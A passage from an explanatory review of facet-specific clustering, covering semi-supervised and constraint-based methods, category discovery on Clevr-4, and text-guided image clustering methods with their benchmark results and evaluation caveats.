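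Using text makes the clusters easier to understand because each one has a name. It also replaces the bias of an architecture with the biases of two models trained on human language, which probably favour attributes that people often mention. A caption for a handwritten 3 might give the digit but not the stroke width, and the language model would then have no evidence for proposing stroke width as a facet.

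The method can still find criteria that its users had not considered. Liu and colleagues applied it to AI-generated portraits of people in different occupations. It proposed hair colour and hair style as well as familiar criteria such as gender. Grouping by hair showed that the image generator, DALL·E 3, tended to give chief executives short, dark hair.

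## Experiments with a few labels or constraints

Users who know which facet they want can label a few items, or say whether a few pairs of items belong together, and let an algorithm extend these decisions to the rest of the data. A handful of decisions is often enough to indicate the facet. Whether the algorithm can then group the data by that facet depends on how the data is represented and on how the algorithm assumes clusters relate to labels.

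### The cluster assumption and pseudo-labels

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones. Mey and Loog (2019) write in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* that many semi-supervised methods assume nearby items are likely to share a label. Under the cluster assumption, two items count as close if they lie in the same cluster. A method can then find the clusters from the unlabelled items and use the labels only to name them.

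Many methods apply this assumption by using pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as if a person had supplied them. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) covers methods that work roughly as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled items.
2. Predict a label for every unlabelled item.
3. Keep the most confident predictions as pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain on the labels and pseudo-labels together, and repeat from step 2.

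In experiments on tabular data, *CAST* (2023) found that pseudo-labels were generally more reliable in dense regions than in sparse ones. This can only hold if each dense region mostly contains one class. Suppose a representation of toy blocks has colour on one axis, with red at 5 and blue at −5, and shape on the other, with cubes at 1 and balls at −1. A user who wants to sort by shape labels one red cube and one blue ball. Every red ball is 2 away from the labelled cube and 10 away from the labelled ball, so a classifier that copies the nearest label calls it a cube. For the same reason, it calls every blue cube a ball. Half of the blocks get the wrong label, and these labels look reliable because one labelled block is so much closer than the other. Retraining on these pseudo-labels reinforces the colour grouping.

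If the user had labelled a red cube and a red ball instead, one cluster would have contained two conflicting labels, a sign that the clusters follow the wrong facet. The classifier would also have classified the blue blocks correctly, but by a small margin. A blue cube is 10 from the labelled cube and about 10.2 from the labelled ball, so a confidence threshold would probably exclude it.

### Shape labels on colour clusters

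More labels do not always help. In the large dataset with ten colours and ten independent shapes, each colour cluster contains all ten shapes in equal shares. If the user labels some items by shape and the algorithm gives each colour cluster its most common label, accuracy is about 10% whether the user supplies ten labels or ten thousand.

Splitting the data into all 100 combinations of colour and shape removes this error, because every item in a cluster has the same shape. But each cluster then needs its own label. The table shows the expected accuracy when the user labels randomly chosen items and the algorithm guesses at random for items in any cluster without a label.

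| Labels | 10 colour clusters | 100 colour-shape cells | 10 shape clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 69% |
| 30 | 10% | 33% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| 500 | 10% | 99% | 100% |

Covering all 100 cells takes 100 labels if the user picks the items, but about 519 on average if the items are drawn at random, because many fall in cells that already have a label. Covering only the ten shape clusters takes 10 labels if the user picks the items and about 29 on average if they are random. Each additional facet multiplies the number of cells, and so the number of labels needed. Splitting Clevr-4 by all its facets would produce more cells than it has images.

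Another remedy is to account for some of the features before looking for clusters. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) proposes this for data in which some features cause the label and others are its effects. It assumes that items share a label if their effects fall in the same cluster after accounting for the causes. Similarly, the whole set of blocks separates by colour, but blocks of one colour separate cleanly by shape. The user still has to know which features to account for.

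### Choosing between candidate partitions

The algorithm needs far fewer answers from the user if it already has the right partition among a few candidates, such as those that a multiple-clustering method returns. Suppose the two candidates are colour and shape, and each independently divides a large dataset into two equal groups. The user wants to group by shape, and answers "same" or "different" for randomly chosen pairs.

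A random pair has the same colour with probability 1/2, whatever its shapes are. The colour partition is therefore wrong about half of the pairs, and each answer about a random pair has an even chance of ruling it out. The probability that it remains after m answers is 2⁻ᵐ, which is below 1% after seven. Even with 1,000 candidates, all independent of the one the user wants, 17 answers leave less than a 1% chance that any wrong one remains.

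If m random items have labels, the chance that colour divides them in exactly the same way as shape is 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, so five labels are as informative as four answers about random pairs. A user who can choose the pair needs only one answer, because a red cube and a red ball share a colour but not a shape. With ten equal groups per partition, a random pair is less informative. Most pairs differ in both colour and shape, so the two partitions disagree on only 18% of pairs, and it takes 24 answers to bring the chance that the wrong partition fits every answer below 1%.

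These calculations assume that the facets are independent in the labelled data. If the user has labelled only red cubes and blue balls, colour and shape fit every label equally well, and more labels of the same kind would not help. The unlabelled data may contain red balls, and if the user wants to group by shape, an algorithm that chose colour would get all of them wrong. A few exceptions in the labelled data make it possible to choose between the facets, but the user has to give more answers than if the facets were independent. If 5% of the labelled items are red balls or blue cubes, the two partitions disagree on 9.5% of random pairs, and the user needs 47 answers instead of seven.

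Labels that cover only some classes are particularly likely to fit more than one clustering by coincidence. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that has labelled its spaghetti and penne and wants a model to find macaroni and fusilli among its other products. The model must group the products by type of pasta and not by packaging colour, although both clusterings are valid. But if the labelled spaghetti always came in blue packets and the penne in red ones, the labels would fit both. Vaze and colleagues make a related criticism of the ImageNet-100 benchmark, where a few labelled classes are often not enough to determine how to divide the others.

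### Must-link and cannot-link constraints

A must-link constraint requires two items to share a cluster, and a cannot-link constraint requires them to be in different ones. *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David, 2016) describes such pairs as the most common way to add supervision to clustering. The user can supply them without naming the clusters or knowing how many there are. Constraints can also imply others. For example, if A and B must be together, and B and C must be apart, then A and C must be apart.

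The simplest way to use constraints is to forbid any partition that breaks them. For the four parcels, with weights of ±2 and lengths of ±1, k-means produces the light/heavy grouping. A user who wants short/long might require the two long parcels to be together and the two light parcels to be apart. These constraints rule out light/heavy, but k-means still doesn't produce short/long. Putting the short, light parcel by itself satisfies both constraints and gives a smaller sum of squared distances to the cluster means, 13.3 compared with 16 for short/long. The constraints exclude some partitions but don't change the distances k-means uses to rank the rest.

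Metric learning uses the same constraints to change the distance. Let the squared distance between two parcels be

u × (difference in weight)² + v × (difference in length)²,

and choose u and v to make must-link pairs as close as possible, while keeping the total distance between cannot-link pairs at 1 or more. The two long parcels differ by 4 kilograms and have the same length, so their squared distance is 16u. The two light parcels differ by 2 yards and have the same weight, so their distance is 2√v. The best choice is u = 0 and v = 1/4 or more. Weight then no longer matters, and k-means separates short parcels from long ones at a cost of zero. The new distance would also apply to thousands of parcels that the user never mentioned.

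This works easily because weight and length are separate features, unlike digit and stroke width in MNIST. Ashtiani and Ben-David proposed a more flexible approach in 2015. The user clusters a small sample, and an algorithm then searches for a mapping of the data under which k-means approximately reproduces the user's clusters.

### Same-cluster queries

An algorithm can choose which pairs of items to ask the user about, instead of being given constraints in advance. Ashtiani and colleagues designed one for a user who has a partition into k clusters in mind. Their algorithm assumes that each cluster has a margin, meaning that every item outside the cluster is more than γ times as far from the cluster's mean as any member is, for some γ greater than 1.

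1. Pick items at random and ask which cluster each belongs to, until one cluster has enough known members. Each such question takes at most k same-or-different questions, one for each cluster.
2. Average the known members to estimate the cluster's centre.
3. Sort the remaining items by their distance from this centre.
4. Ask whether the item in the middle of the list belongs to the cluster. If it does, search the farther half in the same way, and otherwise the nearer half. This finds the point in the list where the cluster ends.
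5. Remove the cluster, and repeat until all k are found.

Step 4 takes about 20 questions per cluster for a million items. For a fixed margin and chance of failure, the total number of questions grows in proportion to k² log k + k log n, where n is the number of items. Ashtiani and colleagues were mainly interested in computing time. They proved that finding the best k-means solution is NP-hard even when its clusters have a margin of about 1.84, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. The user's answers make the problem feasible to solve.

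The method is also useful for choosing a facet, because several partitions of the same data can have a margin. Suppose thousands of parcels lie very close to the four corners (±2, ±1). Outsiders are about 4.1 times as far from a cluster's mean as its members are in the light/heavy partition, and about 1.4 times as far in the short/long partition. The algorithm can recover either partition, depending on the answers, although light/heavy scores better on the plain k-means objective.

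The smaller margin raises the bound on the number of questions, because the bound contains the factor 1/(γ − 1)⁴, which is about 34 for the short/long partition. If the parcels' weights were ten times as far apart, the margin would shrink to about 1.005 and the factor would exceed a billion. The margin can also disappear. If weights vary continuously between −2 and 2, a short parcel of average weight is as close to the centre of the long group as the heaviest long parcel is, so no sphere around that centre contains all the long parcels and no short ones.

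Later papers relax some of these requirements. *Semi-Supervised Active Clustering with Weak Oracles* (2017) allows the user to answer "not sure". A single "yes" still places an item, as do k − 1 definite answers out of k. *Approximate Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2017) drops the margin condition and tolerates some wrong answers, but it looks for a partition that nearly minimizes the k-means objective, which would be little use to someone who wants short/long when light/heavy has a lower objective value. *Exact Recovery of Mangled Clusters with Same-Cluster Queries* (2020) recovers the user's own clusters under weaker assumptions than Ashtiani and colleagues made.

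### When unlabelled data help

Unlabelled data would be most useful if they reduced the number of labels a user must supply. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) examined how large this reduction can be without assuming anything about how the labels relate to the data. They gave the semi-supervised learner the exact distribution of unlabelled items, which is a generous advantage.

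In the simplest case that Ben-David and colleagues studied, items lie on a line and their label changes at an unknown threshold. The labels place the threshold in the gap between the last item labeled one way and the first labeled the other. Knowing the distribution lets the learner choose the point that divides the items in the gap equally, which halves the largest possible error, but only another label can narrow the gap. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for thresholds and for classes made up of several intervals, knowing a smooth distribution reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor. They conjectured that the same holds in general.

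Mey and Loog report that Darnstädt and colleagues proved a slightly modified version of this conjecture in 2013 for classifiers of limited complexity, when some classifier makes no errors. The saving can still be large, because the "constant" can grow with the complexity of the classifiers. For unlimited complexity, the conjecture is false, and a semi-supervised learner can solve some problems that no purely supervised one can.

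Ben-David and colleagues also proved a general version of the failure with colour clusters. Suppose a learner uses unlabelled data to restrict itself to a set of "compatible" classifiers. If some possible target differs from each of them on more than a fraction ε of the items, the learner's error on that target is at least ε, however many labels it receives. In the example with ten colours, every classifier that gives one shape label to each colour cluster mislabels 90% of the items.

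Even when each class forms its own bell-shaped cloud, the point of lowest density between the clouds may not be the best place to divide the classes. In one example, where two equally common clouds have different widths, dividing there increases the error by about a quarter. In another, where the clouds have different shapes, it doubles the error.

Singh and colleagues (2008), however, concluded in *Unlabeled Data* that semi-supervised learning can do significantly better than supervised learning for large classes of problems. The two results are compatible. As *Relatively Smart* (2026) summarises the field, unlabelled data do not improve worst-case error rates when any distribution is possible, but they can help greatly with particular distributions or when the labels have a suitable relationship to the data. The benefit may also be limited to part of the data. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised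 Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) cites a 2007 proof by Rigollet that, under the cluster assumption, additional unlabelled items cannot reduce the error outside the clusters.

The direction of cause and effect is one proposed test of whether a suitable relationship exists. Mey and Loog describe an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that unlabelled data can help if the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, but not if the features cause the label. This test does not determine which facet to choose. In Clevr-4, shape, texture, colour and number all cause the pixels, so unlabelled scenes could help a learner find any of these groupings but carry no information about which one the user wants.

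### Category discovery on Clevr-4

Generalized category discovery differs from standard semi-supervised learning in that the labels cover only some of the classes. The algorithm must recognise those classes among the unlabelled items and form new clusters for the rest. For each of the four facets of Clevr-4, Vaze and colleagues provide labels for half of the images in five of the ten classes, or about 2,100 to 2,300 images. The other 6,100 to 6,400 images are unlabelled and come from all ten classes.

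They first tested SimGCD, then the leading method. It trains a representation with a contrastive objective that also pulls together images with the same label. At the same time, it trains a classifier on pseudo-labels, using the prediction for each augmented view of an image as the target for the other view. The table shows its percentage accuracy on all unlabelled images for each of three starting points.

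| Starting point | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 58.1 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 67.6 | 80.1 |
| ViT-B/16, from MAE | 54.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| ViT-B/14, from DINOv2 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 51.3 | 78.8 |

Labels can redirect a model: DINOv2 reaches 87.4% on colour when trained with them, although k-means on its original representation was at chance. But on count, a small network trained from scratch on a few thousand images beats a much larger one pretrained on 142 million. Vaze and colleagues conclude that models inherit biases from pretraining that can be hard to overcome. The networks also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. A bias towards shape does not explain every result either, since DINOv2 is the best starting point for texture.

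*Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, because all the methods in the next table start from the same CLIP model and receive 16 labelled images for each of five classes. The first runs a version of k-means that uses the labels but leaves the representation unchanged. GCD, the original method for this task, retrains the representation with the contrastive objective before clustering. OAK, the paper's own method, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds a few adjustable inputs, with a separate set for each facet.

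| Method | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with labels | 13.4 | 77.6 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| GCD | 58.2 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 42.1 |
| OAK | 64.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 44.4 |

The first row is almost the same as the result for k-means on CLIP with no labels. Eighty labels were far more than enough to distinguish colour from shape, but they had little effect while the distances stayed the same. Once the labels could change the representation, accuracy on colour rose from 11.7% to 96.6%.

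However, other parts of the training can outweigh the labels. Vaze and colleagues trained GCD to group Clevr-4 by colour, once with light cropping and flipping and once with random colour changes. The labels specified colour both times, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 26.1% with the colour changes. When the task was to group images by object count, replacing slight rotations with an augmentation that blanks out part of the image reduced accuracy from 65.2% to 46.6%, presumably because the blanking can hide objects.

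### μGCD and the unlabelled classes

Vaze and colleagues traced most of the remaining errors to the classes without labels. SimGCD scored at least 95% on the labelled classes of every facet, but only 40.2% on new textures and 53.9% on new counts. They suspected that poor pseudo-labels caused these errors, and designed μGCD to improve them. μGCD first trains a representation as GCD does, then adds a classifier and uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher assigns pseudo-labels to images, and the student learns to reproduce them. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, so a few bad pseudo-labels have less effect on later ones. Another loss term encourages the student to use all the classes.

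Over all unlabelled images, μGCD scored 69.8% on texture, 94.9% on shape, 99.5% on colour and 75.5% on count. It averaged 84.9%, compared with 80.1% for SimGCD and 79.7% for GCD. The next table shows accuracy on the new classes alone and includes OAK's results with about 2,000 labels per facet.

| Facet | GCD | SimGCD | μGCD | OAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 45.3 | 40.2 | 55.5 | 66.5 |
| Shape | 90.5 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 99.0 |
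| Colour | 88.5 | 95.1 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Count | 60.1 | 53.9 | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| Average | 71.1 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 83.3 |

OAK has the highest average, but it starts from CLIP, while the other three train a ResNet-18 from scratch. It also gives the names of the labelled classes to a language model, which suggests names for possible new classes. Its advantage therefore does not come only from using the same labels better.

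The models picked up the right facet but scored low on count because they could not cleanly separate similar numbers of objects, such as seven and eight. The labelled scenes contain one to five objects and the new classes six to ten. When Vaze and colleagues plotted the representations of GCD, SimGCD and μGCD, the scenes lay in order of the number of objects, even beyond five.

More labelled classes can help with such boundaries. In *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025) used simple images whose classes they could define by position, orientation or shape while other attributes varied. They trained a network on the known classes, then ran k-means on its representations of images from the new ones. Accuracy rose with the number of known classes and, for position and orientation, eventually levelled off. It was higher for new classes that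 lay between known ones than for those that lay outside their range, as the counts of six to ten objects do in Clevr-4. On photographs of birds, they found no consistent difference in accuracy between new species from the same families as the known ones and new species from different families.

Some scores for new classes may also be too high. The usual evaluation matches all of a model's outputs to classes in whichever way gives the best total, even though the labels have already fixed the meaning of some outputs. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one known class and one new class. The model puts 46 items of the new class in the known class's output and 44 items of the known class in the new output, and gets 12 right. The usual evaluation swaps the two outputs, so the 90 errors count as correct. On Herbarium 19,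 a collection of plant specimens, this matching inflated accuracy on new classes by up to 25.63 percentage points. The effect is probably small on Clevr-4. Each labelled class there is about a fifth of the labelled categories, so losing even one would usually reduce accuracy on those categories well below the observed 95%.

### Photographs with one or several sets of labels

Most benchmarks for category discovery have a single set of labels, so a method can do well on them without learning the criterion from the labelled items. On the bird photographs, k-means on DINOv2's representation scores about 68% with no labels, and μGCD starting from the same model scores 74.0%. Labels matter much more for car models, where k-means scores 29.4% and μGCD scores 76.1%. Averaged over birds, cars and aircraft, μGCD scores 58.7% when it starts from the older DINO model. *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained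 Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) lists 64.4% for DebGCD, a 2025 method. *OmniGCD* (2026) extends the task to text and audio, and reports gains of more than 20 points on new classes in two audio collections. None of these results show whether a method could switch to a different facet of the same data.

Wang, Mo and colleagues tested this on photographs of people labelled by action, location and mood. Each method received 16 labelled images per class for half the classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the unlabelled images, with CLIP as the starting point for all three.

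| Method | Action | Location | Mood | New moods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with labels | 60.2 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| GCD | 78.3 | 77.8 | 52.1 | 40.6 |
| OAK | 86.9 | 85.9 | 78.4 | 87.4 |

OAK assigned the right action, location and mood to 70.3% of the 127 photographs that had all three labels, compared with 52.3% for GCD. Retraining the representation helped GCD with actions and locations but made it worse at mood, especially on the new classes. Only two of the four moods had labels, so GCD may have learned some other difference between the 32 labeled photographs that did not apply to the other two moods.

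## Benchmarks in which the user names the criterion in words

A user can write "group by mood" and have models trained on images and text group the photographs, without labelling any examples. The user can switch to another facet by changing one word. Researchers have tried two main designs. In one, a multimodal language model (a language model that also accepts images) describes every image according to the stated criterion, and a program groups the descriptions. In the other, words related to the criterion determine which part of an image's representation counts when the program measures distances.

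### Grouping descriptions

Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced IC|TC in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*. The user supplies a criterion in words and the number of clusters, K.

1. A multimodal model describes each image, with a prompt that includes the criterion.
2. A language model gives each description a short label, then merges the labels into K cluster names.
3. The language model assigns each description to one of these names.
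4. If the result is not what the user had in mind, the user edits the criterion and runs the method again.

For IC|TC, Kwon and colleagues used the open model LLaVA to write the descriptions and GPT-4 for the other steps. They grouped 9,532 photographs of people by action, location and mood, with accuracies of 77%, 82% and 79%. SCAN, which receives no criterion, scored 40%, 36% and 25%. Naming the criterion makes little difference if the method would have found that grouping anyway. In another test, where the criterion was the object in the picture, SCAN scored 98.9% and IC|TC 98.7%.

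A criterion can also exclude a facet. When Kwon and colleagues grouped 160 photographs by occupation, male craftsmen tended to end up among the labourers. An instruction to ignore gender reduced the gender imbalance in the craftsman cluster from 27.2% to 4.4%.

A free-text answer can include facets the user did not ask about. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *ESMC*, asked LLaVA for the species of a flower and got "pink rose", which mixes colour with species. Instead of the written answer, their method uses the numbers LLaVA computes internally at each word of a prompt such as "The color of the flower is". These numbers can be converted into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. For a photograph of a black car, "black" scores high at the word "color" and "red" scores low. ESMC runs k-means on these scores, then trains a small network on the images nearest to each cluster centre.

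To test the idea, they also encoded LLaVA's written answers with CLIP and grouped the results. Using the internal scores instead of the answers, before any training of the small network, raised NMI from 9 to 55 for the direction people were facing. But the written answers did slightly better for sunglasses (68 against 64) and for the rank of playing cards (44 against 39). The test is also a little unfair to IC|TC, because IC|TC uses a language model to read the descriptions, and that model can ignore differences in wording.

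### Projecting images onto words

The second design relies on models like CLIP, which represent images and sentences as vectors in the same space. If the criterion is colour, a language model first lists words such as "red" and "green", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The program then projects each image's vector onto the subspace that the word vectors span, which keeps only the part that a combination of them can express. CRL (2025) works this way. Multi-MaP and Multi-Sub (both 2024) instead learn an invented word for each image. In Multi-Sub (Yao, Qian and Hu, 2024, *Customized Multiple Clustering via Multi-Modal Subspace Proxy Learning*), this word is a weighted mixture of the listed words, so "red" should get most of the weight for a picture of a red apple.

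Projection works well only if the words define the right direction. In the toy blocks example, colour is at 5 and −5 on one axis and shape is at 1 and −1 on the other. If "cube" and "ball" define a direction exactly along the shape axis, projection leaves only 1 and −1, and k-means groups the blocks by shape. If the direction tilts 16 degrees towards colour, the red cube lands at 2.34, the red ball at 0.42, the blue cube at −0.42 and the blue ball at −2.34. With equal numbers of each block, two-cluster k-means then groups them by colour, although the user asked for shape. *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) calls this problem semantic leakage and adds two steps to CRL's projection to reduce it.

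### Training on pairs of sentences

CoTeMIC, which Wang, Li and colleagues published in November 2026, replaces the projection with a transformation learned from text.

1. GPT-6 lists 20 colours and 20 fruits. The program combines every colour with every fruit in ten sentence patterns, which makes 4,000 pairs. One text in each pair mentions both attributes ("A photo shows a cherry. The fruit is red."), and the other mentions only colour ("The fruit is red.").
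2. CLIP encodes the texts. A small network, the text router, learns to give both texts in a pair similar representations and to separate texts with different colours.
3. A second small network adjusts the image representations to suit the router, which has only been trained on text. It learns to give two cropped or flipped versions of an image similar outputs, while a penalty keeps the overall spread of the outputs roughly as it was.
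4. A final layer assigns the clusters. Its training rewards confident assignments, clusters of similar size, and agreement between images that match the colour words in similar ways.

The second step resembles contrastive learning with augmentations. The fruit changes while the colour stays the same, so the router learns to ignore the fruit. Changing a red cherry into a red banana is much easier in a sentence than in a photograph.

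To measure how well the router excludes other facets, Wang, Li and colleagues divided the average distance between images that differ only in the requested facet by the average distance between images that share it and differ in the others. For colour on Clevr-4, the ratio was 0.80 for CLIP alone, so the other facets affected distance more than colour did. The ratio was 3.60 for CRL and 6.26 for CoTeMIC.

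The next table shows the percentage accuracy on Clevr-4 as they added the parts of the method.

| Method | Shape | Colour | Count | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on CLIP | 78.0 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| K-means after the text router | 85.4 | 90.5 | 32.8 | 31.3 |
| Full CoTeMIC | 96.5 | 94.5 | 34.9 | 33.5 |

Every row uses the same encoder, and most of the improvement came from the router. For count and texture, accuracy stayed near a third. OAK, which also starts from a CLIP model but learns from a few labelled images, did better on both, especially texture. Labelled examples may help more with facets that are hard to put into words. Clevr-4's textures, for instance, include both "checkered" and "chessboard".

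### Scores under 16 criteria

Wang, Li and colleagues compared CoTeMIC with 11 other methods on seven datasets of fruit, faces, flowers, playing cards, small photographs and rendered scenes. Each dataset has two or four criteria, 16 in all. The table shows NMI for three criteria and the mean over all 16.

| Method | Criterion in words? | Clevr-4 colour | Clevr-4 texture | Card number | Mean of 16 |
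|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC | no | 58.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 23.4 |
| DDMC | no | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15.6 | 31.5 |
| IC\|TC | yes | 68.5 | 8.2 | 61.0 | 45.3 |
| ESMC | yes | 60.4 | 7.7 | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| MLLMMC | yes | 81.1 | 10.1 | 30.5 | 54.9 |
| Multi-MaP | yes | 75.2 | 13.7 | 32.3 | 53.6 |
| Multi-Sub | yes | 83.3 | 15.8 | 34.8 | 58.9 |
| CRL | yes | 88.4 | 14.7 | 32.3 | 59.5 |
| CoTeMIC | yes | 92.4 | 22.1 | 44.3 | 68.9 |

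MLLMMC uses a multimodal model both to find criteria and to learn a representation for each. The five methods without a criterion averaged between 22 and 32, and the earlier text-guided ones between 45 and 59. The words may not explain the whole gap, because the text-guided methods also build on LLaVA or CLIP. The words did not always help. On texture, MSC, an older method that looks for several stable clusterings, beat every text-guided method except CoTeMIC. CoTeMIC scored below IC|TC on card number, ESMC on the direction of faces and Multi-Sub on the environment in CIFAR-10 photographs.

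The comparison is most useful for ranking methods that share the same models. All the text-guided methods used either LLaVA-1.5-7B or CLIP ViT-B/32, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of method. On card number, replacing CRL with CoTeMIC raised accuracy from 35% to 52%, while keeping CRL and replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised it to 83%. CoTeMIC with SigLIP reached 89%.

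The researchers also helped the methods by supplying the criteria and the number of clusters. CoTeMIC needs the other criteria as well, because its sentence pairs have to mention the attributes that the router should ignore. When the researchers trained the router only on sentences about the requested attribute, accuracy on fruit colour in the Fruit360 dataset fell from 77% to 60%. A user who wants to cluster by colour would therefore benefit from also naming species as an attribute to ignore.

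The class names may have influenced the word lists in the paper's supplement. The prompt asks GPT-6 only for common names of flowering plants, but the first 40 of the 80 names it returns are the 40 species in the flower dataset, in the dataset's order, apart from a few synonyms. An open request would be very unlikely to produce this order. The list of colours likewise begins with the four colours of Fruit360. A user who doesn't know the class names might get lower scores. The ranking of the methods is less likely to be affected, because the researchers tried to give all the text-guided methods the same words.

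Scores for the same method also vary between papers. The ESMC paper reported an NMI of 61 for environment on CIFAR-10 and 93 for the colour of fruit, but when ESMC was rerun for comparison with CoTeMIC, using the same version of LLaVA, it scored 18 and 56.

### Searching for better words

If the first list of words does not suit the image encoder, a program can try others. Zhao and Mac Aodha (2025) do this with a method called ITGC in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*. A language model proposes specific concepts, such as "bird wing color: red", and CLIP or LLaVA scores every image for each concept. K-means groups the images by these scores. The program then measures, without using labels, how compact and well separated the clusters are. The language model receives all the earlier lists and their results, then proposes new concepts.

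On the photographs of people, ITGC with CLIP scored 80% for action, 87% for location and 85% for mood, somewhat higher than IC|TC. But the search doesn't directly measure whether the clusters follow the request. Compact clusters based on clothing would score well in the search even if the user had asked for mood, so the search relies only on the language model's interpretation of the request to match the user's criterion.

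ITGC's results on Clevr-4 are puzzling. Zhao and Mac Aodha report 76% for count and 36% for colour, whereas CoTeMIC scored 35% for count and 94% for colour. They report nearly the same pattern for SimGCD, a method that Vaze and colleagues had found much better at colour than at count. Swapping the count and colour columns would make the papers' results broadly consistent, but nothing in the ITGC paper confirms that the columns were mixed up.

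### Products and newer models

Shops often need to group products by several attributes at once, without knowing how many groups there are. *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system for requests such as "organize athletic footwear by brand and intended activity". A multimodal model writes a caption for each product, limited to the requested attributes, and a text encoder turns the caption into numbers. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, forms small initial groups. A language model then compares these groups, starting with the closest pairs, and decides which to merge based on the captions of the five products nearest each group's centre.

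In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder itself to follow instructions. They started from Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent model that turns images and text into one list of numbers, and gave it a product together with an instruction. Two products are a positive pair if they share every attribute the instruction names, so the same two cups can be a positive pair under "material" and a negative pair under "colour". They tested the model on 449 grouping tasks with 5,373 products from categories absent from the training data. The table gives the V-measure, which equals NMI as defined earlier, and the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance.

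| Method | V-measure | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Sub | 30.2 | 0.07 |
| ITGC | 46.6 | 0.21 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 49.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 50.9 | 0.22 |
| Guideline-driven agent | 74.9 | 0.58 |
| CIM-Embed | 95.0 | 0.92 |

The second column is the better guide because, with only about 33 products per task on average, chance overlaps inflate the V-measure. Recent general-purpose encoders received the instructions but followed them poorly. CIM-Embed had the advantage of training on similar product tasks, and it used the product text, while ITGC and Multi-Sub used images. Xu and colleagues also used the test labels to choose HDBSCAN's settings, but with fixed settings the V-measure was still 90.2.

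They then applied CIM-Embed to Clevr-4 without further training. The version with the best average had a V-measure of 95 for shape, 90 for colour, 42 for texture and 39 for count. Texture and count were thus again the weakest facets, even with a newer and much larger encoder. The model clearly responded to the instruction on this dataset, since naming one of the other facets lowered the average score by 60 points. It mostly did not on CIFAR-10, where none of the ten versions gained even one point on environment when instructed to group by environment instead of by type of object.

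None of these studies tests how well a frontier multimodal model of late 2026 can sort the images itself. CoTeMIC uses GPT-6 only to write words and sentences. The low scores for count and texture are therefore evidence about the encoders tested, and a model that can examine each scene closely might do far better.

### Letting a language model propose the criteria

A user who does not know what a collection contains may have no criterion to name. *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read batches of image captions and suggest "dimensions" that distinguish them. X-Cluster, Liu and colleagues' system, does this for a whole collection and also chooses the number of clusters. Its accuracy averaged 61.8% over six datasets, almost the same as the 62.0% of IC|TC, which was given the criteria and the numbers of clusters. The scoring somewhat favored X-Cluster,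 because the researchers counted whichever of its three levels of detail matched the labels best.

Measuring whether the proposed criteria are good is harder. Liu and colleagues asked people to list further valid criteria for each dataset, which raised the number for one set of everyday photographs from four to 17. They then counted how many of these the system found. They did not penalise extra proposals, because people can think of any number of valid criteria and a wrong one is hard to define. A system could therefore score well by proposing hundreds of criteria, which the user would still have to choose from.

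X-Cluster uses a language model to shorten its list of proposed criteria by merging similar ones and removing irrelevant ones. The paper gives "High resolution" as an example of an irrelevant criterion, but someone choosing photographs for a printed poster would want to group them that way. In such a system, the language model narrows the choice of criteria before the user sees any of them.

### Ambiguity within a named criterion

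A single named criterion can produce coarser or finer clusters. Kwon and colleagues used IC|TC twice to group photographs of musicians by instrument. With seven clusters, it separated violins, guitars and other individual instruments, and matched the corresponding labels for 96% of the images. With two clusters, it separated brass from strings and matched the corresponding labels for 98%.

Even when the user also specifies the number of clusters, more than one grouping can fit the request. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of red, burgundy, green and yellow fruit, and the user asks for four clusters by colour. A program that merges red with burgundy and splits green evenly into light and dark has followed the request, but its accuracy against the four labels would be 62.5% and its NMI 0.80. The colour of a single item can also be unclear. LLaVA classified one apple as green, while CLIP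 classified it as yellow, which was also its label in the dataset. Wang, Jia and colleagues suggest that people might call it yellow-green.

Some criteria have more than one meaning. "Mood" can refer to the person in a photograph or to the whole scene, and Kwon and colleagues wrote separate prompts for the two. Xu and colleagues point out that the "environment" labels for CIFAR-10 are based on the place usually associated with the object, not the background in the photograph. An aeroplane on a runway is therefore labelled "air", and all frogs are labelled "water", so a method that correctly described the runway would lose points. This may be one reason why IC|TC, MLLMMC and ESMC, which all rely on LLaVA's descriptions of the images, scored only 10 to 18 on environment in the CoTeMIC comparison, while Multi-Sub scored 48.

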